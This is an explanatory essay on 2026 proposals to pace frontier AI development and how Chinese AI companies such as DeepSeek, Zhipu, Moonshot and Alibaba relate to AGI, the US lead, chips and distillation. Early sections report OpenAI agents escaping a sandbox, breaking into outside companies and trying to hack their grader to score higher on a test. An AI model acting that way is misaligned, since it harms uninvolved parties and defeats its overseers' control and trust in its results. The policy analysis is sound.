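# Chinese AI Companies, the Goal of AGI and the Call to Slow Down

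## The proposal to slow AI down and the Chinese companies it concerns

In 2026, American AI researchers and executives gave the name "pacing the frontier" to a set of proposals to deliberately slow the improvement of frontier models, the most capable AI models at any given time. American companies, above all OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build most of these models, and Chinese companies follow some months behind. Several Chinese founders have said they aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work. Whether their companies could also accept a slowdown depends a good deal on which slowdown is proposed and on what the founders mean by AGI.

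The term AGI is loosely defined even in English. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI's 2023 statement, refers to "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which is a stricter standard than matching them. Neither wording includes a test, so two people can agree on everything a model does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

### What the Americans proposed

The proposals followed an accident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026. Its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been a leading advocate of faster AI. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reported that the breach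 forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and that Altman later told a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development".

On 28 July, a week after the disclosure, employees of the leading American laboratories published a statement titled *Pacing the Frontier*. The Next Web reported 1,134 signers in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the count passed 1,200 within a day. Chief executives and chief scientists were among them. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers wanted the means to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, which is less than a demand to slow down.

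They worried that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that nobody can predict well how this would affect the speed of progress. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors, with little human involvement. Each generation could then speed up the development of the next. The blogger thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the statement as companies by the following day.

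In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry should slow down now. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because AI was helping to build it. He also cited the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had assigned them, sacrificed some of its members for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

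Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to align them (make their behaviour match what their developers intend) and safeguard them, and that outside evaluators would confirm they had done so. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers from them. Today's models are worth studying, and he believed an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

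His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and it would need government support.
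3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible".

The essay appeared on 12 September. Altman agreed the same day and promised the same access for evaluators, according to Financial Express's *'We must slow the pace'* (2026). Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. President Trump rejected the idea the next day. Altman then made a longer statement. He distinguished pacing from stopping and said that OpenAI most clearly needed the government's help with international coordination, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. The companies could begin on the rest without waiting for a law.

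Two more essays came out on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five elements for American legislation: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. He called a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He also announced steps that Anthropic would take without a law. According to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), Anthropic put off pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, and will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. These delays are short compared with the year or two that Amodei had hoped in September to gain.

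Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different approach in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, which could loosen as safety techniques improve, and they wanted developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold of capability. They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, as a yardstick alongside other tests. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. Altman and Brockman did not name China, but they wrote that developers "must continue to compete commercially and nationally" while working on common standards, which leaves open how much either kind of competition would have to give way.

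### Amodei's terms for China

Amodei did name China, and Chinese readers argued over his terms. His September essay limits the slowdown to what the American lead allows. He wanted pacing to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes a stronger sentence, in which he made it a key part of pacing "to keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible". On this argument, the democracies can slow down only because they are ahead, and a smaller lead would leave them less time to work on safety.

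Amodei therefore paired the slowdown with measures to hold China back. NDTV, in *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, listed the main ones: no sales of advanced AI chips to China, tougher action against chip smugglers, and an end to what he called "unauthorized distillation" by firms under authoritarian governments.

Chips matter because they provide most of the computing power, or compute, that developers need to train and run models. American export controls restrict the sale to China of the most advanced chips and the equipment for making them, but the controls have gaps. Chinese companies can rent the best American chips remotely in data centres in Southeast Asia, and the Trump administration has been open to selling Nvidia's H200 chip, though Beijing has avoided it in order to develop its own industry. Estimates of the resulting difference in compute vary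 widely. Just Security, an American law and policy site, cited a Federal Reserve analysis of October 2025 that put the American share of the world's high-end AI compute at about 74 percent and China's at 14, a ratio of roughly five to one. 80,000 Hours, in *China's AI runs on American chips*, put the ratio at about sixteen to one a year later. The two estimates may measure different things, but by either one Chinese developers have much less compute than their American competitors.

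In distillation, a developer prompts one model, usually a stronger one, to generate text and then trains another model on that text, as Toner (2026) explained in testimony to the United States Senate. Developers routinely distill their own models, for instance to make a smaller version that is cheaper to run, but American officials and developers accuse some Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission and on an industrial scale. In April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a bill against the practice, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

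Coordination with China comes after these measures in Amodei's plan and does not replace them. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, summarised what he proposed to seek from Beijing as four ascending levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. Amodei thought an agreement on a global pause was unlikely. In November he restated the third step of his plan as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and welcomed a new American hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He also backed three bills in Congress on chips, as thezvi noted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

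For a Chinese company this is a lopsided offer. The chip restrictions stay in place whether or not it slows down, and the stated aim is to keep it behind. The state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War" manual. Among Western critics, the New Indian Express columnist pointed out that Amodei asked the United States to slow down and to widen its lead at the same time. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but thought that Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he had shown it. Bauschard asked which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last.

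One answer to the charge of contradiction is that if Chinese developers make part of their progress by learning from American models, a slower frontier slows them too, and the United States could ease off without losing much of its lead. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published by ChinaTalk, makes this case at length. It calls this kind of progress "drafting", a cycling term for riding close behind the leader to meet less wind. Drafting includes distillation, copying efficiency gains that American laboratories have already proven, training on the same specialised datasets at a lower price, reading researchers' blog posts, and theft. If drafting gives Chinese companies about six months of progress, and American companies hold back their new models for an extra six months, Chinese companies lose about six months of new models to learn from. The six-month figure is an assumption,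 and the argument weakens to the extent that Chinese companies can find the next improvements by themselves.

### The Chinese developers

Seven companies matter most here. Four are young firms that live mainly from their models.

- **DeepSeek**, in Hangzhou, grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that its founder Liang Wenfeng also started and that paid for its early work. It became famous in January 2025 with a model that rivalled the best American ones and that it claimed to have trained for about $6 million. It publishes the weights of its main models.
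- **Zhipu**, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, came out of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its main models are the GLM series, most of them with open weights.
- **Moonshot AI**, also in Beijing, counts Alibaba among its backers and makes the Kimi models. It has published the weights of its leading models since 2025.
- **MiniMax**, in Shanghai, has had money from both Alibaba and Tencent. It publishes its main language models and keeps its video models closed.

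The other three are large internet companies, and AI is only one of their businesses. **Alibaba**, known for online shopping and cloud computing, develops Qwen, a family of mostly open models, though it has kept some of the strongest closed. **Tencent**, which owns the messaging app WeChat, develops Hunyuan and has published some versions. **ByteDance**, the company behind TikTok, runs the chatbot Doubao on mostly closed models. 80,000 Hours put Doubao's monthly users at about 380 million; ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly users.

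A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. When a company publishes them, anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and change it. A closed model stays on its owner's computers, and customers can only send it requests. This difference matters for any slowdown because a company that finds a danger can withdraw or restrict a closed model, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied. An open-weight developer therefore has to take nearly all its precautions before release.

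Open weights also make it hard to earn money. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together take in about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. A delay of a few months that OpenAI could absorb may be more serious for a start-up in Beijing, especially if its customers can switch to a competitor's free model in the meantime.

### What the Chinese term for AGI can mean

The Chinese term for AGI is *tongyong rengong zhineng*. *Rengong zhineng* means "artificial intelligence", and *tongyong* means "general" in the sense of "for general use", as in the Chinese term for a general-purpose chip. The term can therefore mean either a machine that equals people at most intellectual work or AI that does many jobs instead of one, as any modern chatbot does.

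In April 2023 the Politburo, the group of about two dozen officials at the top of the Chinese Communist Party, announced after a meeting that China should attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, create an environment for innovation and take care to prevent risks. Translators of this much-quoted sentence commonly use "artificial general intelligence", which would mean that China's leaders took up the goal of AGI five months after the release of ChatGPT. The wording also fits a second reading, in which they may only have meant that China needed large language models of its own.

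So people dispute whether "China is racing to AGI", and some of the evidence cited for it concerns something else. The American intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment for 2025, which Just Security quoted, concluded that China almost certainly has a national strategy to displace the United States as "the world's most influential AI power by 2030". A government could pursue that goal with factory robots, cheap models and exports, without believing in AGI. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, argued that "every month counts" because the American lead was only six to nine months. That estimate concerns how far behind China is and doesn't establish whether China is aiming for AGI.

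What founders mean is often clearer than what officials mean on this point, because many founders use the English abbreviation "AGI" even when speaking Chinese, and it has the stronger meaning. But we can infer little about the state's ambitions from a founder's. A company may be trying to build AGI while its government mainly wants useful software.

### Three ways to slow down

People who ask whether Chinese companies would "accept a slowdown" may mean any of three things, and a company could reasonably refuse one and accept another.

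A company slows alone when it delays its own training or releases while its competitors carry on. OpenAI did this in September 2026 when it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what Altman and Brockman called "a real competitive cost". Axios compared the laboratories' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain from restraint but each does better by abandoning it, whatever the other does. Slowing alone would probably be harder for a Chinese company than for an American leader, because the frontier and the other followers would keep moving. When the leader slows, its followers have less to copy.

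**Slowing together with rivals.** Each company slows down on condition that the others do. This removes the competitive disadvantage, provided that everyone keeps the bargain and can see that the others are keeping it. Amodei's second step is such a plan, but it covers only companies in democratic countries. Unless Chinese developers made an arrangement among themselves, they would join only at the third step, in which governments negotiate. Compliance is difficult to check. Amodei's model for his speed limit on recursive self-improvement was SALT, the Cold War talks between the United States and the Soviet Union that capped the number of missiles. The New Indian Express columnist objected that a satellite can count missiles, while a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes.

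If the state sets the limit by law, a company's willingness to slow down matters much less. Amodei preferred regulation to voluntary promises for this reason. According to *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, a hostile article in The American Conservative that quotes his September essay, he wanted rules that cover "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". A founder who would never slow down alone might welcome such a rule because it also binds his competitors. He might also lobby against it, or comply only on paper.

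How a lagging company weighs these choices may depend on how dangerous it thinks the technology is. The New Indian Express column describes a mathematical model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. Depending on factors such as the size of the gap, the value of winning and the harm from losing control, both players pause, both race, both want to pause but fear the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. In the last case, which the columnist thought Amodei assumed, the laggard stops sprinting if it comes to believe a catastrophe would be worse than it had thought, but not if its chip supply is cut. If this is right, the beliefs of Chinese founders and engineers about the danger deserve at least as much attention as their access to chips. However, the model has only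 two players, while a Chinese company has half a dozen rivals at home as well as the American ones.

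## The AGI-Next summit of January 2026: how companies that are behind see AGI

On 10 January 2026, about six months before the American employees published their statement, leading figures from several Chinese AI companies met in Beijing for the AGI-Next summit. Zhipu organised it with Tsinghua University, Bloomberg reported. The speakers discussed what to build next and how far China was behind the United States. In the panel discussion, nobody proposed slowing AI down, and the moderator did not ask about it.

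Four people gave the main talks. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist and a professor at Tsinghua, had brought the group together. Yang Zhilin founded and runs Moonshot AI. Lin Junyang was technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, and Yao Shunyu had recently left OpenAI to become chief AI scientist at Tencent, according to The Standard's *AI trend shifts from simple chat to intelligent agents*. Tang, Lin and Yao then joined a panel with Yang Qiang, a pioneer of federated learning, a way to train a shared model without collecting everyone's data in one place. DeepSeek sent nobody because it was busy with a new model, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, an abridged translation of the event.

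On 4 March, Lin announced that he was leaving Alibaba. His departure "rattled China's AI sector", according to Caixin's *In Profile* (2026). In August he announced his own company in Shanghai, Pragmatik Labs, which researches AI agents for the digital and physical worlds. Tencent is among its investors, according to *Former Alibaba Qwen AI model leader founds new AI company* (Fung, 2026). Yang and Yao still held the posts they had in January when Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the institute GovAI, mentioned them in an essay replying to Amodei's September essay.

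### What the speakers meant by AGI

Nobody on the summit's panel offered a test for recognising AGI. Lin came closest to a definition, according to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*. He said that popular requests, such as recommending a product, are easy, and that true AGI means solving the rare problems that nobody else has solved. Tang described AGI as a project of many years. He recalled that when his group founded Zhipu in 2019, it was asking whether machines could think even a little like people, and he thought AGI was worth the investment because it brings no quick results. Neither man said at what point a company would have achieved AGI. On their account it is a direction of research, so a regulator who wanted a threshold would have to define one.

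The panel was more specific about the next technical step, which they called self-learning. Roughly, this means that a model keeps improving through its own experience and relies less on data people prepare for it. Yao said self-learning had already begun and would come gradually. As an example, he said Anthropic's model Claude could write 95 percent of the code for its own project. Lin thought training AI might become a standardised job that a machine could take over, and that automated AI researchers might not even need much self-learning. Yang Qiang described agents as evolving in four stages, from the present one, in which people set the goal and break it into steps, to the last, in which the systems do both themselves.

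These ideas are close to the recursive self-improvement that worried the American signers in July. At AGI-Next the speakers treated them mainly as research opportunities, although Lin also raised a danger. He wanted future models to respond to their surroundings and decide for themselves what to do, without waiting for a person to prompt them. He worried more that such a model would do something wrong than that it would say something wrong, and gave the hypothetical example of throwing a bomb into a conference venue. He compared the remedy to raising a child, who needs the right values as well as abilities. He still called self-learning with real agency "a critical next step". A leading Chinese engineer had therefore described the general kind of risk that later led the Americans to ask for a slowdown, half a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but he did not conclude that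 anyone should slow down.

Yang Zhilin had explained his own idea of AGI at length in February 2024, in an interview that ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision* translates. He said that in 70 or 80 years of AI research the only thing that had worked was scaling, by which he meant adding more compute, more data and more of the other ingredients. He divided AGI technology into three levels:

- At the bottom is scaling combined with predicting the next word. Every company does this in the same way, and OpenAI was ahead because it had invested in it for longer.
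- In the middle are two unsolved problems: how to represent everything, from a book to a three-dimensional world, in one general form, and how to overcome the shortage of data through what he called "AI self-evolution".
- At the top are the abilities that users notice, such as handling long documents, planning in several steps and following instructions.

Yang saw Moonshot's opportunity in the upper levels, where companies had not yet settled on the same methods. He compared AI to a black box with two cables, one for power and one for data. He said the next generation would have to work without the data cable, turning electricity alone into intelligence.

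He also said that AGI and commercial products were both goals in themselves. He expected that user data would eventually drive progress more than larger base models would, so a company that cared too little about its users might never reach AGI. On this view, a slowdown that delayed products would set back research as well as reduce sales. However, the interview is nearly three years old, and Moonshot has since begun to publish its model weights. Customers who run a downloaded copy need not send any data back.

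### Why they thought they were behind

The panel's moderator, Li Guangmi, asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company in three to five years would be Chinese. In the Geopolitechs transcript, Lin answered 20 percent and called that optimistic. Bloomberg instead reported that he put the chance of any Chinese company leapfrogging the likes of OpenAI and Anthropic with fundamental breakthroughs at "less than 20%".

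Tang warned against reading too much into the success of Chinese open models. In Bloomberg's translation, he said that "the gap may actually be widening". Geopolitechs has a milder version, in which the gap "may not have narrowed". Caixin's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026) supports Bloomberg's version, reporting that speakers thought the best closed American models were far ahead and that their lead could grow.

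Yao was only partly pessimistic, although Bloomberg counted him among the pessimists. He told Li that a Chinese company was "highly likely" to become the leader. He argued that once somebody has shown that a technical path works, Chinese teams quickly reproduce it and sometimes do it better, as they did with electric cars. But he attached conditions, above all a solution to the shortage of compute. He was much less sure that Chinese companies could find a new path themselves, and when Li asked which company would most likely lead a new paradigm by 2027, he named OpenAI.

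All of them blamed compute to some extent. Lin said that the US might have 10 to 100 times as much compute as China. He gave no source, and the estimates of five to one and sixteen to one mentioned earlier suggest that the upper part of his range is too high. He cared more about how companies use their chips. He said that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of compute into research on the next generation of models, while his own team used most of its compute to serve existing customers. He called this the difference between innovation by the rich and by the poor. He saw one advantage for the poor, which is that they have to fit their algorithms and hardware tightly together because they have no compute to waste.

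He also admitted that he had not dared to make a prediction in 2021, when Alibaba's chip designers asked him what kind of model people would be using in three years, about the time a new chip takes to develop. The answer turned out to be the Transformer, the design already in use, and Alibaba missed a chance to build a chip for it early.

Yao listed several causes besides the number of chips. China cannot yet make the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, and its chip software is weaker. Chinese businesses are less willing than American ones to pay for software. He thought the culture of research mattered most. Chinese researchers prefer problems already known to be solvable, and many laboratories are preoccupied with benchmark scores (he made an exception for DeepSeek). Few people will work on something like long-term memory for models, where nobody knows whether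 they will succeed.

Tang responded to the shortage by proposing a different measure of success, "intelligence efficiency", which is the gain in intelligence for each unit of resources. He called brute-force scaling the dumbest way to raise the upper limit of intelligence. A company with few chips has an obvious interest in promoting this measure, but it may still be a sound one.

The speakers had other reasons to sound gloomy in public. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) cited an analyst who suggested that they were lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's H200 chips. Some of their remarks would fit that explanation. Tang asked the government for a better business environment, and Li closed by appealing for more compute for young researchers. But Zhipu's shares had started trading two days earlier, and new investors do not usually welcome a founder's warning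 that he may be falling further behind. The speakers' complaint about compute also matches earlier outside estimates, so it could be true even if lobbying explains why they emphasized it.

### How large the lag is

Researchers usually measure the lag in months, by finding how long ago the leading companies released a model about as good as today's best Chinese or open-weight model. The result depends on which models they compare and on which tasks.

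Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models lagged by about four months. In July the British government's AI Security Institute found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. For most of 2025 the institute had estimated the gap at six to ten months. Its comparison concerned cybersecurity tasks, so it doesn't establish how far behind these models are in areas such as mathematics or law.

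The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on a wider range of subjects, including software development, mathematics, natural science and abstract reasoning, and placed it about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own report had put it roughly level with current American models. CAISI's private tests put it closer to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. It nearly matched the leaders only in mathematics. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* remarked that the agency probably has a political agenda. CAISI also claimed that the gap was widening, but an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis showed it holding fairly steady.

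The newest figures are from late November. Epoch put Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (2026). The article projects that the lag could reach nine months, because the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad and American developers have improved their defences against distillation. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47 points to the leader's 65, but the index had recently changed its methods, and some of the tests it added were unfavourable to Chinese models.

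Another much-quoted figure measures the gap in test scores rather than in time. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence reported that Chinese models trailed American ones by only 3 percent, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* gives the underlying scores on the LiveBench benchmark as 81.1 for a DeepSeek model and 83.4 for Anthropic's. To convert the difference into months, we would need to know how long the leaders took to gain their last 2.3 points, and gains near the top of a test can be slow.

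Six to seven months is probably the best single estimate of the lead for late 2026, but it compares only released models. A laboratory with a stronger unreleased model is further ahead, and longer safety testing before release would increase the hidden part of its lead.

### What a slowdown would do to the gap: an illustration

A simple calculation shows why the terms of a slowdown matter so much to companies that are behind. Its speeds are invented, so it is not a forecast.

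If the lead is four months, the low end of the British estimate, and leaders and followers both make one month's worth of progress each month, the gap stays the same. If the leaders then slow to half speed while the followers keep their pace, the gap shrinks by half a month every month, and the followers catch up after 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8 months.

Suppose instead that half of the followers' progress comes from imitating the leaders, and that this half slows when the leaders do. The followers' speed falls to 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75. The gap shrinks by only a quarter of a month every month, so closing it takes 16 months.

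If chip controls also halve the followers' speed, it drops to 0.375, below the leaders' 0.5. The gap then grows by an eighth of a month every month, so after a year it is five and a half months. Cutting the followers' speed by only a third would be enough to stop them from gaining.

The result is sensitive to the starting point. If the lead were seven months, the followers would take 14 months to catch up without imitation and 28 months with it.

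If American companies slowed down, it would make sense for a Chinese company that depends little on imitation to welcome the slowdown but not join it. By staying out, it would catch up within a year, but if it also went to half speed, it would remain four months' worth of progress behind. A company that gets half its progress from imitation would also gain ground by staying out, but more slowly. To catch up faster, it would have to do more of the research that the leaders used to do for it. This takes compute, and Lin said that customers were already using most of his team's compute.

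Under strict chip controls, the company falls further behind whatever it does, and slowing down voluntarily widens the gap more. It would do better to accept a deal in which the United States lifted the controls and the company ran at half speed, because the gap would then stay at four months instead of growing to five and a half. Amodei's terms exclude this deal, since he wants coordination with China and export controls at the same time.

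The calculation ignores that imitation should get harder as the followers approach the leaders. There is less left to copy, so the last month of the gap may take longer to close than the first. Losing chips also does not slow a company in proportion. ChinaTalk's study of an American slowdown points out that each step up in capability needs several times more compute, so a laboratory that gives up much of its compute loses less ground than one might expect. Lin's figures suggest the same, since companies with a tenth of the compute or less were only months behind. The controls would probably have to remove far more than half of the followers' chips to halve their speed.

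Recursive self-improvement could overturn the calculation, because the leaders would keep getting faster and a four-month lead might become impossible to close. A follower that believes this has a strong reason to want the leaders to stop and an equally strong reason to keep going itself.

The illustration also treats the followers as a single group, but a Chinese company that slowed down alone might lose its customers to Alibaba or DeepSeek long before it had to think about OpenAI. And the illustration is based only on position in the race, while a founder who thought the frontier was dangerous enough might accept a permanent four-month gap, or even prefer that somebody else reach the frontier first.

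### The dispute over distillation

Much of this result depends on how much of the followers' progress comes from the leaders, which is also the most disputed number in the calculation. Most of the argument is about distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Chinese companies of distilling its models. In a May policy paper on American and Chinese AI leadership, it argued that the United States should protect its lead in compute, "the most important ingredient for developing frontier AI models", and assumed that Chinese laboratories depend on large-scale distillation of American models. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on distillation, according to Tom's Hardware.

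In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, listed this dependence among the paper's unfounded assumptions. But his reply is mostly about Anthropic. He doubted that a company that had paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations of pirating half a million books was the right one to complain, and he referred readers to an argument that Anthropic's broad language could harm American developers. Both points may be fair, but neither is evidence of how much Chinese companies distill or how much it helps them.

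ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind the United States, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow it closely. By that estimate, following shortens the gap by about seven months. This includes every form of following, not only distillation, so a company could truthfully deny relying on distillation and still depend heavily on the leaders. Because the estimate measures the gap and not the followers' speed, it does not confirm the illustration's assumption that half of that speed comes from imitation, although it suggests that the share is not small.

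Yao's remarks at the summit are useful evidence because he was not answering an accusation. He said that Chinese teams are confident of mastering a method such as pretraining within months once it has been proven to work, but are reluctant to try one that nobody has proven. This kind of dependence requires only knowing that somebody else has succeeded, not stealing or buying their output. American companies can hardly hide their success while they sell the product.

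If Chinese models fall further behind this winter, it will be hard to tell how much of the delay is due to obstacles to distillation and how much to a shortage of chips. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026, and American developers increasingly hide their models' chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before its answer and that a rival could learn from. The Information reported that this was becoming a problem for DeepSeek, according to Tom's Hardware. In the same period, the American government tightened the rules on renting chips, and Reuters reported that Zhipu had delayed its releases because it lacked chips.

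### Whether any American lead would be large enough

Amodei's plan makes the slowdown depend on the size of the American lead, and Qian doubts that the lead can ever be large enough. On a visit to Washington, several people told her that stricter export controls and measures against distillation would put the United States further ahead and make it more comfortable with slowing down. She asked them how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She concluded from the policies Americans propose that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better".

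Qian thinks the obstacle is psychological. Measurements have consistently shown Chinese models to be behind, yet many Americans still believe that China is catching up or about to win. When the measurements do not support this belief, these Americans turn to other advantages that China is supposed to have, and Qian goes through them one by one.

Of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, despite American worries about returning researchers such as Yang Zhilin and Yao Shunyu. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do, and a shortage of compute leaves their researchers less free to try new ideas. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but the power is of little use without advanced chips. Its supposed wealth of data gives it little advantage,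 because developers in both countries train on much the same, mostly Western, internet. Qian concludes that people mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for capabilities. She argues that as long as the anxiety lasts, "get ahead first" will serve as a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI.

Amodei's essay implies that any lead allows the democracies to slow down somewhat, and that a larger lead allows them to slow down more. He does not name a lead that the United States must reach first, and he wanted companies to start slowing down at once.

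The rule limits the delay to the size of the United States' lead, but it doesn't give a usable number because estimates of the lead differ. Some in the summer put it at four months, while CAISI found eight. Neither is close to the extra year or two of safety work that Amodei hoped for, unless the followers slow down too. In the illustration, followers that depend on imitation do slow down, so leaders who are four months ahead gain eight months of extra time by working at half speed for 16 months. The rule also requires the United States to use up the lead that Amodei wants to keep "as large as possible". An official who was anxious about China would want to keep some of it in reserve, which again raises Qian's question of how much.

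Many safety measures would reduce America's lead over China by almost nothing. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would affect the race by perhaps 1 to 2 percent. Fear of China is therefore a weak argument against those demands. It is a better argument against a long slowdown by one side, but the blog notes that most people who discuss a full pause want a mutual one.

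If Qian is right, a Chinese company cannot get better terms by falling behind. Tang and Lin said publicly in January that the gap was large and might be growing, and by November the United States had tightened its restrictions further. Ding adds that stricter chip controls will make cooperation on safety harder, particularly if governments come to rely on verification built into the chips.

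## DeepSeek: what Liang Wenfeng told investors in May 2026

DeepSeek sent nobody to the January summit, but on 20 May 2026 its founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke to investors online for about four hours, while the company was raising outside money for the first time. According to a leaked transcript, he told them that DeepSeek's goal is AGI, that its products are by-products, and that it succeeds because it practises "restraint" (*kezhi*). He mostly meant that DeepSeek should turn down business that distracts it from AGI, so the word is little evidence that the company would agree to a slower pace.

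### A leaked transcript

The host of the meeting asked the investors not to record it or pass on figures, especially the number of chips. In July, a PDF of a purported transcript spread across the Chinese internet. Gelonghui, a Chinese financial site, published the full text, noting that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it. The Low Down, a newsletter on Asia's digital economy, translated some of the questions and answers with a similar disclaimer. Sinocism (2026), a newsletter on China, translated another version, which a Chinese account had lightly edited and posted on 23 July.

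Speech-recognition software seems to have produced the text. Some sentences break off, and others make little sense. At one point an investor asks how DeepSeek should divide its researchers between an unsolved problem and catching up with "Office" and "MIS". These are probably mistranscriptions of Opus and Mythos, two Anthropic models, although The Low Down took "MIS" to be Miles, a framework for training models.

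Other evidence supports the main points of the transcript. A month before the leak, Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang had repeatedly told investors in May that he was committed to AGI. The newsletter writer Linas noticed that the pricing rule in the transcript roughly matches a profit margin DeepSeek published in early 2025. Liang also describes cutting a model's price to a quarter, and DeepSeek made a 75 percent discount permanent that same month (Yicai Global, *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent*).

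The transcript is therefore probably genuine in substance. Liang repeats his main arguments so often that a few misheard words would not change them. Numbers he mentions only once are much less certain.

### The money before and after the leak

DeepSeek's first funding round closed in June and raised more than $7.4 billion at a valuation of over $50 billion, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. Liang, who had owned nearly 90 percent of the company, put in about $3 billion himself. Most of the other investors had to invest through a partnership he manages, and they cannot sell for five years. They also have no voting rights, as The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reported. The exception is a state-backed AI fund, which invested about $150 million directly and can vote.

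DeepSeek was raising a second funding round when the transcript appeared. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, reported for Bloomberg on 25 July that DeepSeek had told some prospective investors it was suspending the deal. Their sources said this was partly because Liang was frustrated by reports about his remarks to the first investors. Bloomberg had not verified the transcript, but Liang's reaction is easier to explain if he said something close to what it contains.

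The suspension did the company no lasting harm. DeepSeek had been looking for at least 10 billion yuan in July. By 22 October it had raised about 100 billion yuan ($15 billion), according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*. Tencent and the battery maker CATL were among the biggest investors. A month later DeepSeek had published no details, but Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* found investors' names in company records, including the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Telecom. Investors gave Liang about twice as much as in the first round, even though anyone could by then read online that he thought DeepSeek was far behind the Americans and short of chips.

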